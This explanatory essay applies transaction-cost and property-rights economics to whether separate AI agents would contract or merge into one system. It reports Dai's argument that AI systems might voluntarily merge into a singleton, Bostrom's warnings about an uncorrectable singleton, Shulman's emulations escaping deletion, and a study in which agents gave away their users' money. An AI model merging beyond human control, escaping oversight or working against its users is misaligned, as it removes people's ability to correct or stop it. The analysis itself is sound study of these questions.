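# When separately built AI agents would have incentives to integrate into a single system

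## What it would mean for separate AI agents to become one

An AI agent is a software system that takes in information, plans, and acts towards goals on behalf of a person or an organisation, which economists call the principal. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, uses "principal" for anyone who deploys an agent, from a shopper with an automated assistant to a platform that handles its customers with one. Some companies already let agents deal with other companies. Walmart, for example, uses agents from the vendor Pactum to negotiate small purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to Liang and Xu's *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026).

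Many developers build agents, so agents with different makers and principals will often have to work on the same job. They can remain rivals, cooperate under agreements, or be replaced by one system that does all their work. Companies face a similar choice when they decide whether to buy from a supplier or take it over, and economists have studied that choice since Ronald Coase wrote about it in 1937. Dai (2008) extended the comparison to AI systems in a mailing-list post, *trade or merge?*, and suggested that merging might suit them better than it suits companies. Merging AI systems would also change how many separate systems people have to oversee and how easily they could stop one.

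### Competing, contracting and merging

For example, a warehouse company might use an agent built by Developer A to schedule staff, packing and loading docks. A delivery company might use an agent built by Developer B to route its lorries, which carry most of the goods leaving the warehouse.

Suppose the delivery company's lorries stand idle each morning while warehouse staff finish packing. Suppose also that packing overnight would cost the warehouse company an extra $300 a day in wages and save the delivery company $500 a day in drivers' time. Packing overnight would then make the two companies together $200 a day better off.

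If the agents compete, each pursues its own user's interest, with no agreement between them. The warehouse agent has no reason to schedule a night shift, because its user would pay the wages and the delivery company would get the saving. If they contract, they stay separate but cooperate under an enforced agreement. The delivery company could pay the warehouse company any sum between $300 and $500 a day for overnight packing, and both would gain. If they merge, or integrate, both give up independent control, and one system with one goal replaces them. That system would choose the night shift without any payment, because it would weigh the $300 in wages directly against the $500 saving.

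An outcome is Pareto optimal when no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. Morning packing is not Pareto optimal, but overnight packing is, as long as no further savings are available. This holds whatever the delivery company pays, because the standard rules out waste but does not determine how the parties share the savings. Even with no payment, overnight packing would be Pareto optimal, although the warehouse company would be $300 a day worse off than before.

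Making and keeping an agreement also involves transaction costs, which are the costs of dealing with another party. Shahidi and colleagues list the usual ones as learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance. If the two companies spend $50 a day checking that the pallets are ready and settling disputes, $150 of the $200 gain remains. If they spend $250, they are better off leaving the lorries idle. A merger avoids much of this expense but can bring agency costs, which are the losses when someone acting for you has different aims or needs monitoring. For example, the manager of a combined company may prefer a larger fleet to a more profitable one.

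### Degrees of integration

Between rivalry and a full merger lie several intermediate arrangements. They differ mainly in how much control each party gives up.

The loosest form of integration is a shared communication protocol, a common set of rules for messages. Google announced one, the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A), in April 2025, and in June handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open software projects. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, explains how an exchange works. The delivery agent would fetch the warehouse agent's "Agent Card", a machine-readable description of the tasks it accepts, prove its identity, and send a request, say for a loading dock at six. The warehouse agent could answer at once or open a task whose progress the delivery agent can follow, and the task can pause until someone supplies more information or an approval. The delivery agent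 sees only what the warehouse agent sends back, not its reasoning, memory or tools. Each side therefore gives up very little. It publishes a description and accepts a common format, but can still turn down any request. More than 150 organisations back the protocol, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), and its uses include supply chains, but Rijo puts actual use at 5 of 22 AI firms.

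A party to an enforceable contract gives up the freedom to change its mind about whatever the contract covers. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) uses a small board game to compare such contracts with ordinary promises. Two language-model agents cross a grid of coloured squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each move, and each often needs chips that only the other holds. In one version, an agent can promise to supply chips for its partner's later moves and then break the promise. In another, the agents negotiate first, a separate model writes their terms into a structured file, and both must accept the file. The game's software then transfers the chip whenever the partner steps onto a listed square, and an agent that cannot supply the chip scores zero. The equivalent for the two companies would be a payment that goes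 through automatically if sensors record the pallets at the dock by six.

Wyse and colleagues also tried contracts in ordinary language, where a judge model rereads the whole negotiation at every turn and decides whether the agreement covers the move. Most commercial contracts are closer to this kind, and they are incomplete, meaning that they do not settle what happens in every situation. A contract for overnight packing may have no clause on who pays the night crew when a flood closes the road.

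A common owner can decide questions that a contract between separate owners would leave open. One company might buy both agents, or the warehouse company might buy the delivery company and its fleet. The seller gives up its residual control rights, which are the rights to decide whatever a contract leaves open, usually for money. For an AI agent, these would include the rights to retrain it, choose its customers and switch it off. Common ownership alone does not make the agents work together. The warehouse agent may still minimise storage costs and the delivery agent fuel costs, even when this raises the other's costs.

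Agents with a common goal act on the same objective, which theorists usually describe as a utility function. This function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent tries to make that number as high as possible. The warehouse agent's function might include only wages and storage, and the delivery agent's only driving costs, while a common function would include all of them. Each user would give up having an agent that puts that user first. The agents would still be two systems with separate information, and an operator could shut down one and keep the other.

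This description may not fit present systems well. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite experiments in which language models behaved much as if they were maximising a utility function, and other work that questions whether the models have stable preferences. They also warn that findings on one generation of models may not hold for the next. However, agents may not need explicit utility functions to share a goal. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* considers many copies of one artificial general intelligence, all aligned with one person's intentions, which could run large parts of an economy together.

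The last step, and the only full merger, is a common successor system. Dai describes it as a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of the two original utility functions and receives all the information and physical assets of both. Developers might train such a system from scratch or combine the existing models. Each party gives up its separate agent, so it can no longer simply withdraw. A company can leave a protocol, let a contract expire, sell a subsidiary or restore an agent's old objective, but to undo a successor system, someone would have to rebuild the two agents and divide the assets again.

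Real arrangements do not have to go through these stages in order. For example, two independent companies could instruct their agents to maximise joint profit without either buying the other.

### Who decides

The developer or owner of an agent, its user and the agent itself can have different reasons to favour or resist integration.

A developer earns money from the agent. Compatibility with other firms' agents makes the agent more useful, but also makes leaving easier for customers. Shahidi and colleagues expect that decisions to work with rival agents or exclude them will affect how concentrated the industry becomes and who gets the gains. Developer A might refuse a protocol that would help both users, or buy developer B to sell the two agents as a package.

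The warehouse company cares about packing costs and whether the lorries arrive. It could welcome a contract with the delivery company but still oppose one developer taking over the other, because it would then depend on a single supplier for the software its whole business runs on.

An agent has an incentive to do something when doing it ranks higher on the objective the agent acts on, whether or not the agent has anything like wishes. That objective comes from the developer's training and the user's instructions, and it may serve neither of them well. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 simulated negotiations between language-model agents, in which a buyer and a seller agreed on a quantity and a payment. The patience assigned in the agents' prompts accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides divided the gain. A company can write any level of patience into a prompt, whatever delay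 really costs it. The division also depended on the developer. When both sides used the same provider's models and the same style of prompt, the buyer's average share was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. These negotiations were stylised and lacked the approval steps that companies normally add, but they suggest that a developer's training can lead an agent to give away its user's money.

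At present people decide whether agents integrate. The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting is a template for national legislation from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law. It provides that a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system, even if the outcome was unexpected. The delivery agent could therefore agree on the price of a night shift, and the delivery company would owe the money.

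Legal scholars mostly do not count the AI agent itself among the decision-makers. Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland argues that current AI systems lack legal personality and so cannot give legal assent or hold property (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *McCullagh on Silicon Agents*, 2026). If he is right, an AI agent cannot sell itself or buy another. According to Mik's *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), Deborah DeMott, an authority on the American law of agency, regards agentic AI as a tool "created by its developer and deployed by its user" and as the legal agent of neither.

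This could change in limited ways. Delaware and the legal AI company Norm Ai have proposed an "Artificial Intelligence Company", in which an AI agent would manage day-to-day affairs under close regulatory supervision (PYMNTS, *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*, 2026). The agent could sign contracts, own property and be sued through this entity (Stan, *Delaware AIC*, 2026). The law was still under consideration in November 2026 (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026).

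The argument that agents would choose to merge concerns systems with much more autonomy than companies now grant them. They would need to be able to control resources, make commitments others can rely on, and change their own goals or build a successor. A system might conceivably acquire these abilities in practice before any legislature recognised them.

### Mergers and singletons

If agents kept merging until no independent rivals were left, the result could be what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A combined warehouse and delivery system would not be a singleton, because it would still face competitors, courts and governments.

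A singleton also does not have to be one machine. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, and a moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself. Many independent agents could exist within a singleton and pursue different goals, as citizens do in a liberal democracy. A voluntary merger of all powerful AI systems, which Dai thought possible, is only one way a singleton could form.

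Bostrom saw a singleton as attractive because it could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that independent powers may be unable to solve. The danger is that nothing outside a bad singleton would correct it, whereas a badly run state loses people to other countries, falls behind them or copies their reforms. Surveillance and other security technology might also make a singleton permanent. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form, and pointed to the long growth of political organisation from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies. This trend is weak evidence because it has so far stopped well short of a single authority. Bostrom also noted that some technologies, such as cryptography, could work against some kinds of singleton.

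### A test for integration

Voluntary integration at any scale needs a joint gain, a division of that gain that everyone accepts, and a way to ensure that everyone keeps to the arrangement. Wyse and colleagues describe much the same difficulties for cooperation between AI agents in general.

A merger has to improve on the best available contract. Overnight packing is worth $200 a day, but a contract that costs $50 a day to run already secures $150 of that. Unless a single system finds savings that two agents cannot, a merger adds at most $50 a day, less any agency costs it creates. Whether a merger is worthwhile also depends on whose gain one counts. A takeover that lets developers A and B charge higher prices may benefit them but harm both users.

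How the gain is divided matters too. Suppose the contract leaves each company $75 a day better off. The warehouse company will then reject a merger that leaves it only $70 a day better off, even if the merger raises the total gain from $150 to $200 a day.

Contracts and mergers both pose enforcement problems, but at different times. Under a contract, the warehouse company hires its night crew before it is paid, so the delivery company can demand a lower price once the crew is in place. Economists call this hold-up, which means using a partner's dependence to get better terms after the partner has invested. A merger removes that threat by removing the second party, but moves the risk to the handover. Once the successor system controls the docks and the lorries, a party that discovers that the new goal favours the other side has nothing left to withdraw. Courts and shareholder agreements give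 companies some protection, but autonomous agents would need a reliable way to check the successor's goal before they transferred anything to it.

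## Transaction costs: when merging is cheaper than trading

### Why firms exist

Whether a merger is better than the best available contract depends partly on how much each costs to run. Coase arrived at this comparison in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) by asking why companies exist.

Textbooks of the time described an economy coordinated by prices. If one industry pays more for steel than another, sellers move steel there until the difference disappears. Within a firm, however, a worker changes departments because a manager orders it. Coase wanted to know why managers direct so much production if prices can coordinate it.

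Trading at market prices has costs of its own. A buyer has to find out what the prices are, then negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A long contract avoids repeated negotiation, but the longer it runs, the harder it is for the buyer to foresee its needs, so the buyer agrees on general terms and decides the details later. In employment, for example, a worker accepts a wage and agrees to follow instructions within certain limits, and this one contract replaces a long series of them. The warehouse company could bargain with packers every night over each pallet, but it is cheaper to employ a crew and tell it what to pack.

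Coase also asked why one big firm does not produce everything. As a firm grows, each extra activity may cost more to organise than the last. Managers make more mistakes about where to use people and equipment, and the firm may have to pay more for staff who would rather work somewhere small. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market or leaving it to another firm. Coase expected this point to come sooner when a firm's activities are far apart, unlike one another or exposed to frequent price changes.

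### Specialised assets and hold-up

Coase explained why firms have a boundary but said less about which transactions belong inside it, a question Oliver Williamson spent much of his career on. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) warns that economists can explain almost anything after the fact by pointing to some transaction cost. A merger is justified only if trading costs more than running the merged firm would.

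Williamson puts most weight on asset specificity, the degree to which an investment loses value outside one relationship. A buyer may have many possible suppliers before it signs a contract. Once the chosen supplier has built equipment for that buyer, or its staff have learned how the buyer works, the two depend on each other. Uncertainty then becomes risky, because nobody can write a contract that covers every disturbance. Williamson thinks most people do what they say most of the time, but when the stakes are high, some will exploit a gap in the contract, which he calls opportunism. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026), which applies the theory to company software, also includes a factor from Williamson's earlier work, how often the parties deal with each other.

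A small change to the warehouse example shows how these conditions combine. Suppose overnight packing needs a conveyor that fits only the delivery company's lorries and costs the warehouse company $120 a day over its working life. With $300 in wages, the total cost is $420 a day, still less than the $500 the delivery company saves. The companies agree on a price of $460, so each expects to gain $40 a day.

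Soon after the conveyor is installed, the city changes its rules on night traffic. The contract does not cover this, and the delivery company asks for a new price. The warehouse company cannot recover the cost of the conveyor, so any price above $300 is better for it than stopping. The companies now have $200 a day to divide, the $500 saving less $300 in wages. If they split it equally, the price falls to $400, and the warehouse company loses $20 a day on the whole project. This is an example of hold-up, even though the delivery company has asked for no more than half of the $200.

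A warehouse company that expects this will not build the conveyor, and the two companies will miss a joint gain of $80 a day. If it is unsure, the conveyor is still profitable on average unless the chance of renegotiation is above two thirds, because the company gains $40 a day if the contract holds and loses $20 if it does not. A merger would remove the problem. A conveyor that fitted any lorry would remove most of it, because the warehouse company could then offer its night shift to another carrier.

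How often the companies work together matters because a merger is expensive to set up. Suppose that merging costs $36,500 and saves the $50 they spend on checks and disputes each night they pack. The merger pays for itself after 730 nights of packing, which takes two years if they pack every night and fourteen if they pack once a week.

Researchers had run more than 800 tests of this theory by 2006, and Williamson reports that the results broadly support it. All of this evidence comes from organisations run by people, but similar problems can arise between AI companies. *Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) describes specialist software makers that adapt their products to one general-purpose agent's message formats and permission system. Much of that work has little value elsewhere. The agent's owner can then make the deal worse for them without changing the contract, for example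 by sending users to a rival tool or building its own.

Merging can reduce hold-up, but it also weakens managers' incentives, so firms do not always gain by growing larger. If a buyer could take over its supplier, let it run exactly as before, and step in only when joint action would raise total profit, the combined company should never do worse than two separate ones. Williamson argues that this fails because it depends on promises that are hard to enforce. The new owner promises to let the supplier's managers keep what their division earns and to interfere only when that raises total profit. The managers promise to look after equipment they no longer own. But the owner controls the accounts and can charge the warehouse for the lorries' costs, while neglect of a conveyor may take years to show. The managers therefore have less reason to work hard than when they ran their own company, and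 everyone spends more time on internal politics.

### Dai's argument for merging

The costs of trade, as Dai counted them, include the good deals that two companies miss because neither knows everything the other knows. Merging the companies replaces some of these costs with agency costs, which last as long as the combined company does. Dai argued in 2008 that AI systems could avoid agency costs.

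Two AI systems could instead build the common successor described earlier. Its parts would have no aims of their own, so nobody would have to keep monitoring them. The original systems would need to check only once, during construction, that the successor would pursue the agreed goal. Dai thought this would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. Trade between the two systems would still have its usual costs, so they would be better off merging. Dai concluded that any society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

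The difference can be large. Suppose merging the two human companies costs $36,500 up front and replaces $50 a day in contract costs with $45 a day in agency costs. The merger saves $5 a day, so it takes twenty years to recover the initial cost. An AI merger with the same initial cost and no agency costs would save the full $50 a day and recover that cost in two years.

Dai suggested that minds that cannot merge could get the same result by rewriting their own goals to match. Each would need assurance that the others had really done so, perhaps from a trusted third party. Groups could keep combining this way until only two were left, but those two would have no third party to check them, so this route might stop short of a singleton.

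The argument has some demanding assumptions. If the parties cannot establish in advance what the successor will do, someone has to keep watching it, and agency costs return. Dai also treats an AI as a system that optimises a goal, despite having previously argued against equating intelligence with optimisation. Dai answers that this model may hold for the goals that remain after an AI has settled the questions that do not fit it, such as philosophical ones.

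Merging the agents can also leave conflicts between their owners. The successor has no divisional managers, so it seems to avoid Williamson's problem of unenforceable promises. But if the warehouse company and the delivery company still have different shareholders, they still have to divide the successor's earnings and can still argue about whose costs are whose. Dai's case is therefore strongest for AI systems that control their own resources, or for agents that already have the same owner.

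### Copies and superorganisms

In 2019 Dai described a way to get most of these savings without merging anyone's goals. According to *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, coordination costs grow faster than the number of people and eventually cancel the advantages of size. If every worker is a copy of one AI that follows the chief executive's intentions, almost all the costs of conflicting values disappear. These include monitoring and auditing, costly signalling, and deals that fail because one side knows more than the other.

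A combined firm would also gain on pricing. Suppose a part costs $10 to make and a monopolist sells it for $15 to another monopolist. The buyer treats $15 as its cost, so it makes fewer finished products than it would at $10. A combined firm would decide how much to make based on the $10 cost.

This is integration by expansion. The AI's owner has the incentive, and the rival agents do not have to agree, because the owner can take over their work. Governments might have a similar incentive. The 2019 post suggests that some countries would put all their productive resources under one AI to outcompete the rest.

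Hadfield and Koh also argue that the obstacles to unlimited growth seem to apply to people and not to AI. People can pass on only so much of what they know, and most dislike work, whereas a developer could in principle design agents with no reason to shirk. They cite a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can combine their capabilities or split them up. As it becomes cheaper to keep different capabilities in one firm, and as the same capabilities become valuable across markets, the economy switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few very large ones. But Hadfield and Koh stress that developers cannot be sure what today's agents are optimising. An owner whose copies of an agent do not reliably follow instructions will have to supervise them, and this supervision is an agency cost, as it is with human workers.

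*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) had already explored how copying could solve this problem. The paper concerns emulations, software models of human brains detailed enough to do people's work. A superorganism is a group of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

An operator could save an emulation when it was rested and at its most productive, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. An emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape deletion, but a member of a superorganism would accept it. To keep copies loyal, the operator could test one saved version exhaustively, then run its copies too briefly for experience to change their values. Competition would push wages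 down towards the cost of computer time, and even a modest advantage in productivity would let superorganisms outbid other emulations for hardware.

Two superorganisms that distrusted each other could still keep an agreement. Shulman imagined joint inspection teams, with copies from both sides, that would search both territories for violations. Any member could raise the alarm. Messages would be short and public to prevent codes, and operators would regularly return the inspectors to a saved state so that they could not take secrets back to their own side. Enough such agreements could add up to a singleton through very large-scale contracting, with each superorganism keeping its own values.

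The motive would be partly defensive. Shulman draws on Bostrom's warning that unrestrained competition between emulations could eliminate much that people value, including happiness and humour. Superorganisms would make it easier to form a singleton that could prevent this, but also easier to form a bad one. The argument is about emulated people, but an operator can also save, test and copy other kinds of AI.

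### Cheaper markets and smaller firms

These arguments all concern costs inside an organisation. Agents could also reduce the cost of using markets, which would give companies less reason to do things themselves. Shahidi and colleagues observe that agents may be able to search, negotiate and monitor very cheaply. An agent can ask many suppliers for quotes at once and negotiate for months, because its time costs little. They expect significant shifts in what firms make and what they buy, although they do not say outright that firms will shrink, and they do not consider superintelligence. They also expect new costs. When agents make applying for a job almost effortless, employers have to screen many more applications, and sellers may respond to better-informed buyers by making prices harder to compare.

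In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) make a bolder prediction. In their "headless firm", a user states a request through a personalised interface, a thin layer of standard protocols passes it on, and many small specialist agents compete to do the work. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds infrastructure for businesses that use agents, so they have an interest in the outcome.

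Their argument depends on how costs grow with the number of agents. Without a common standard, each of *n* agents may need its own connection to every other, for a total of *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so twenty agents would need 190 connections. With a shared protocol they need only twenty, and each new agent adds one.

Klein and Wieczorek model the cost of checking a task that involves *k* agents as *bk*^γ + *dqk*², where *b* and *d* set the cost of each kind of check. The first term covers checks on each agent's own output. If the same tests work for many agents, γ is below 1 and this term grows more slowly than the number of agents. The second term covers checks for agreement between agents, and *q* is the share of agents whose results have to be consistent with one another. Because every pair may need comparing, going from five agents to ten quadruples the second term.

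Many small agents therefore suit research or content work, where *q* is low, but not bank ledgers or safety-critical control systems. Overnight packing has a fairly high *q* because crew hours, loading docks and lorry routes all have to fit together. Klein and Wieczorek offer only anecdotal evidence that costs behave as their model predicts, and leave a full test to later work.

Hydari and Muzaffar expect a more selective break-up, in which only some parts of AI products separate. Customers used to buy complete AI products for law or accounting because connecting separate parts was expensive, and a general-purpose agent now does the connecting. Document search and data extraction can therefore become separate services. But an audit also needs a trail of evidence, a review and a professional who signs off on the result. Hydari and Muzaffar advise firms to keep control of these.

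They also warn that the owner of the general-purpose agent gains power by deciding which services users reach. Klein and Wieczorek similarly expect a few massive coordinating firms alongside the many small specialists. The number of firms could therefore rise while control over the connections between them becomes more concentrated.

### When AI lowers both costs

Coase foresaw this disagreement in a footnote. Most inventions change both the cost of organising work and the cost of using the market. If the telephone reduced market costs more than organising costs, it would make firms smaller.

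Suppose the warehouse company needs 60 services, such as cleaning, repairs and delivery, and can either buy each one or run it in-house. Buying a service costs $50 a day in searching, bargaining and checking, on top of the price of the work. The first in-house service costs $5 a day to manage, the second $10, the third $15, and so on, because the managers have more to oversee. The tenth costs $50, the same as buying, so the company runs ten services and buys the other fifty.

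| | Cost of buying a service | Increase in management cost with each further service | Services run in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $50 | $5 | 10 |
| AI halves both costs | $25 | $2.50 | 10 |
| Buying costs fall further | $10 | $2.50 | 4 |
| Management costs fall further | $25 | $0.50 | 50 |

AI makes both buying and managing cheaper in each of the last three rows, but the company stays the same size in one, shrinks in another and grows fivefold in the third. In this example, the result depends on which cost falls by the larger percentage. Dai's prediction corresponds to the case where management costs fall almost to nothing, so any remaining cost of trade makes a single firm cheaper. If the cost of trade vanished first, the company would buy everything from outside.

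Klein and Wieczorek expect better management to produce larger firms in industries where knowledge changes slowly, such as logistics and manufacturing, so the warehouse and delivery companies are fairly good candidates for a merger. In medicine, law and software, they expect specialists to win, because a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up to date over hundreds of clients. But the case for specialists may weaken if large firms can update as quickly, and Hadfield and Koh point out that a firm can copy an improvement in one agent to all its others.

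Cheaper trade also makes the choice less important. If AI cuts the cost of the packing contract from $50 a day to $1, a merger can save at most $1 a day in contract costs, so it would take at least a century to recover its $36,500 cost. AI might also make the merger cheaper. But Dai's assumption that trade would cost as much as before looks doubtful, because fast communication and automatic checking would help with contracts as well as with successors. Hold-up might then be the stronger reason to merge, if the companies would otherwise never build the conveyor.

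### Whether shared goals are enough

The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether matching values would help as much as Dai supposed, because agents with identical values can still coordinate badly. Two copies of the warehouse agent could have the same goal and still send two lorries to the same dock, if each assigned the dock before hearing from the other.

*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) calls one source of such trouble "contextual transaction cost", the cost of passing on what one agent knows about a task in a form another can use. It includes the computing and delay of each handover, details lost in summaries, gradual shifts in meaning, and the effort of checking the result. These costs can arise even when the agents have no conflict of interest. The paper concludes that a group of agents does better only when the gains from specialisation, parallel search, diversity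 and mutual checking exceed these costs plus those of computing and governance.

Dai replied that most coordination costs in the real world do come from differences in values, and pointed to shirking, infighting and red tape, which get worse as companies grow. Dai also expected designers to explore a far wider range of minds than evolution has, and expected competition to reward minds that coordinate well.

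Both can be right. Suppose conflicts of interest cause 90% of the management costs in the warehouse example. Removing them would cut the increase with each further service from $5 to 50 cents. If buying still cost $50, the company would run all 60 services itself, and would not reach its limit until it had 100. Hanson's objection would still limit integration, but the limit would be much higher than the one companies face now. Its level depends on how much of the cost comes from conflict, which nobody in this exchange measured.

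### Context and specialisation

A related dispute in 2025 was about whether AI systems would stay specialised. Seb Krier argued on social media that people overrate individual intelligence, since most innovations come from cooperation and competition. Krier thought that picturing AI as a single genius ignores the cost of running a model and the limit on how much material it can take into account at once, known as its context window.

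*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* replied that people need markets and contracts because they cannot copy knowledge from one head to another. AI systems might share a new skill by copying the relevant weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. The post also noted that the same few frontier models were already the best at nearly every task AI did well. It asked why such systems would "remain separate enough to need trade".

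Commenters found several problems with this. A model needs information about a particular job before it is useful, and giving it that information makes it a specialist. Copied text eventually fills the receiving model's context window. If models instead learn by changing their weights as they work, two copies may become too different to exchange skills easily. One commenter compared copied weights to borrowed software, which takes a lot of work to integrate and may not be safe.

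The post's author replied that a summary is usually enough, and that the knowledge specific to one job is probably small, since people become competent in most jobs within six months to three years. Much of what they learn in that time is general professional skill, which the AI would already have. The disagreement eventually narrowed to whether important new contexts will multiply faster than a single model's capacity to learn them. One commenter guessed that they always would, but the author doubted this was true of jobs in the economy.

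Even if that commenter is right, specialists can still be under common control. A hospital is one organisation, though its surgeons and accountants could not do each other's jobs. Limits on context are a reason to run many copies with different information, but those copies could all pursue the same goal, as in Dai's 2019 argument.

Secrecy is a better reason for separate control. One commenter pointed out that some of the most useful context is private, such as internal company documents. The delivery company might be willing to use the same model as the warehouse company, but it would not want the warehouse company to bargain through a copy that has access to the delivery company's lowest acceptable price.

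## Ownership and control: a formal model of central and separate decision-making

### What an owner can decide

A merger can protect the warehouse company's conveyor from hold-up, but transaction-cost theory does not fully explain why. Suppose the warehouse company buys the delivery company and keeps its former owner as manager. The manager has the same interests as before and could still press for better terms once the conveyor is in place. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, asked what such a purchase changes.

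The model starts from an incomplete contract. A publisher might order a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer and then find that it could sell more. If the contract doesn't cover a second print run, the right to decide on one is a residual control right, which belongs to whoever owns the printing press.

Grossman and Hart assume that the two sides bargain once they know what they have to decide, and always reach the efficient deal. The second print run therefore goes ahead whoever owns the press, but the owner can threaten to refuse and so gets more of the profit. Managers foresee this, so they put less effort into a relationship, such as learning a partner's business, if someone else can claim much of the return. No contract can specify this effort, so ownership matters mainly because it affects what people do before they bargain.

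One firm should therefore buy another when the gain from its own managers' stronger incentives exceeds the loss from the other managers' weaker ones. Moore, in *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*, considers this the theory's main insight: "the cost of integration is simply the dark side of the benefit". The two are linked because two people cannot both control the same press. Coase attributed the limits on a firm's size to a cause separate from the benefits of integration, such as overstretched managers.

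### A chef, a skipper and a tycoon

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) extends the theory to larger groups and illustrates it with the example of a yacht. A chef can spend $100 learning a cuisine that would be worth $240 to a tycoon, the only customer who will pay for it. The chef can serve the meals only on the yacht, which needs a skipper, but any competent skipper will do.

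If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need the agreement of both the skipper and the tycoon. An equal split of the $240 gives the chef $80, less than the training cost, so the chef does not train. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef and the tycoon can hire another skipper and split the $240 equally. The chef then gets $120 and trains. The chef also trains if the chef owns the yacht.

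Now suppose the skipper can also spend $100 learning the history of the local islands, which would add another $240 to the value of the trip. If the chef owns the yacht, the skipper expects only $80 and does not invest. If the tycoon owns it, both the chef and the skipper invest. The tycoon should therefore own the yacht despite investing nothing, because the tycoon is indispensable to both of them. Hart and Moore also show that assets that are useless apart, such as the yacht's hull and its galley, should have one owner, since a second owner only adds another person who can block a deal.

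Hart and Moore use the Shapley value to divide the gains in more complicated cases. A party's Shapley value is the amount its arrival adds to the total, averaged over every order in which the parties could join one at a time. When the skipper owns the yacht, the $240 gain requires all three parties, so only the last to join adds anything. Each is last in a third of the orders, so each gets $80.

### Two managers and a headquarters

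In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) use this theory to ask whether powerful AI would centralise decisions. Their model has two local managers and a headquarters. In the logistics example, the managers could run the warehouse company and the delivery company, and the headquarters could be a scheduling company that coordinates docks and lorries.

The two managers and the scheduler first choose who owns the assets. Under separate ownership, each manager owns one asset, and under central ownership, the scheduler owns both. Each party then decides how much to invest in the relationship, and no contract can fix that amount. Finally, they produce the result and divide it by Shapley value. Either manager can work alone or with the scheduler, but the two managers cannot form a group without the scheduler.

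Two numbers describe the technology. The coordination multiplier, λ ≥ 1, is how many times as much an investment adds when a group controls both assets instead of one. The local autonomy parameter, α, lies between 0 and 1. It compares what a manager's investment adds when the manager works alone and when the manager works with headquarters, using the same asset.

Suppose the warehouse manager could spend an extra day learning to pack for the delivery company's lorries. That day would add $12 if the manager ran the docks alone, $60 with the scheduler's help, and $120 with the scheduler's help and the lorries as well. Then α is 12/60, or 0.2, and λ is 120/60, or 2. The table shows what the day adds when the warehouse manager joins.

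| Who has already joined | Share of orders | Separate ownership | Central ownership, knowledge can move | Central ownership, knowledge cannot move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler and delivery manager | 1/3 | $120 | $120 | $120 |
| Scheduler only | 1/6 | $60 | $120 | $60 |
| No scheduler yet | 1/2 | $12 | $0 | $0 |
| Manager's average return | | $56 | $60 | $50 |

Central ownership takes away the manager's fallback, because a manager without docks earns nothing alone. But it also means a deal with the scheduler brings in the lorries as well as the docks. If knowledge can move, the second effect is larger here, and the manager's return rises from $56 to $60. A day of learning that costs the manager $58 would be worthwhile only under central ownership.

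Central ownership gives managers the stronger incentive when λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has a stronger incentive to invest when it owns the assets. Central ownership therefore produces the larger total surplus if λ > 1 + 3α, which is Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's first proposition.

When α is 0.2, the threshold is 1.6. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so centralisation can also be better below the threshold. At λ = 1.5, the manager's return is $46 under separate ownership and $45 under central ownership, but the scheduler's extra investment could more than make up for the difference.

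In both cases the three parties end up working together with all the assets. Central ownership in this model changes how much effort people expect to be worth making. It does not produce a better timetable from the same effort.

### Knowledge that cannot move

Friedrich Hayek's essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) makes the best-known argument against central control. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently by setting prices and production targets. Hayek replied that no board could have that information, because much of it is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A haulier might know, for example, which lorries will travel half empty tomorrow. According to *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), Hayek also thought such knowledge often changes too quickly to centralise in time. Market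 prices let people respond to what others know without learning it themselves, and *Economy of Minds* (2026) proposes organising groups of AI agents in the same way.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig represent this by giving each manager an information asset, without which the physical asset is useless. If only the delivery manager knows the routes, a scheduler who owns the lorries cannot use the lorries until that manager joins. The scheduler therefore has the same incentive to invest under either form of ownership. The warehouse manager's return falls from $56 to $50 because central ownership removes the fallback and brings no benefit in exchange.

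The second proposition is that separate ownership produces the larger surplus whenever local knowledge cannot be transferred, however large λ is.

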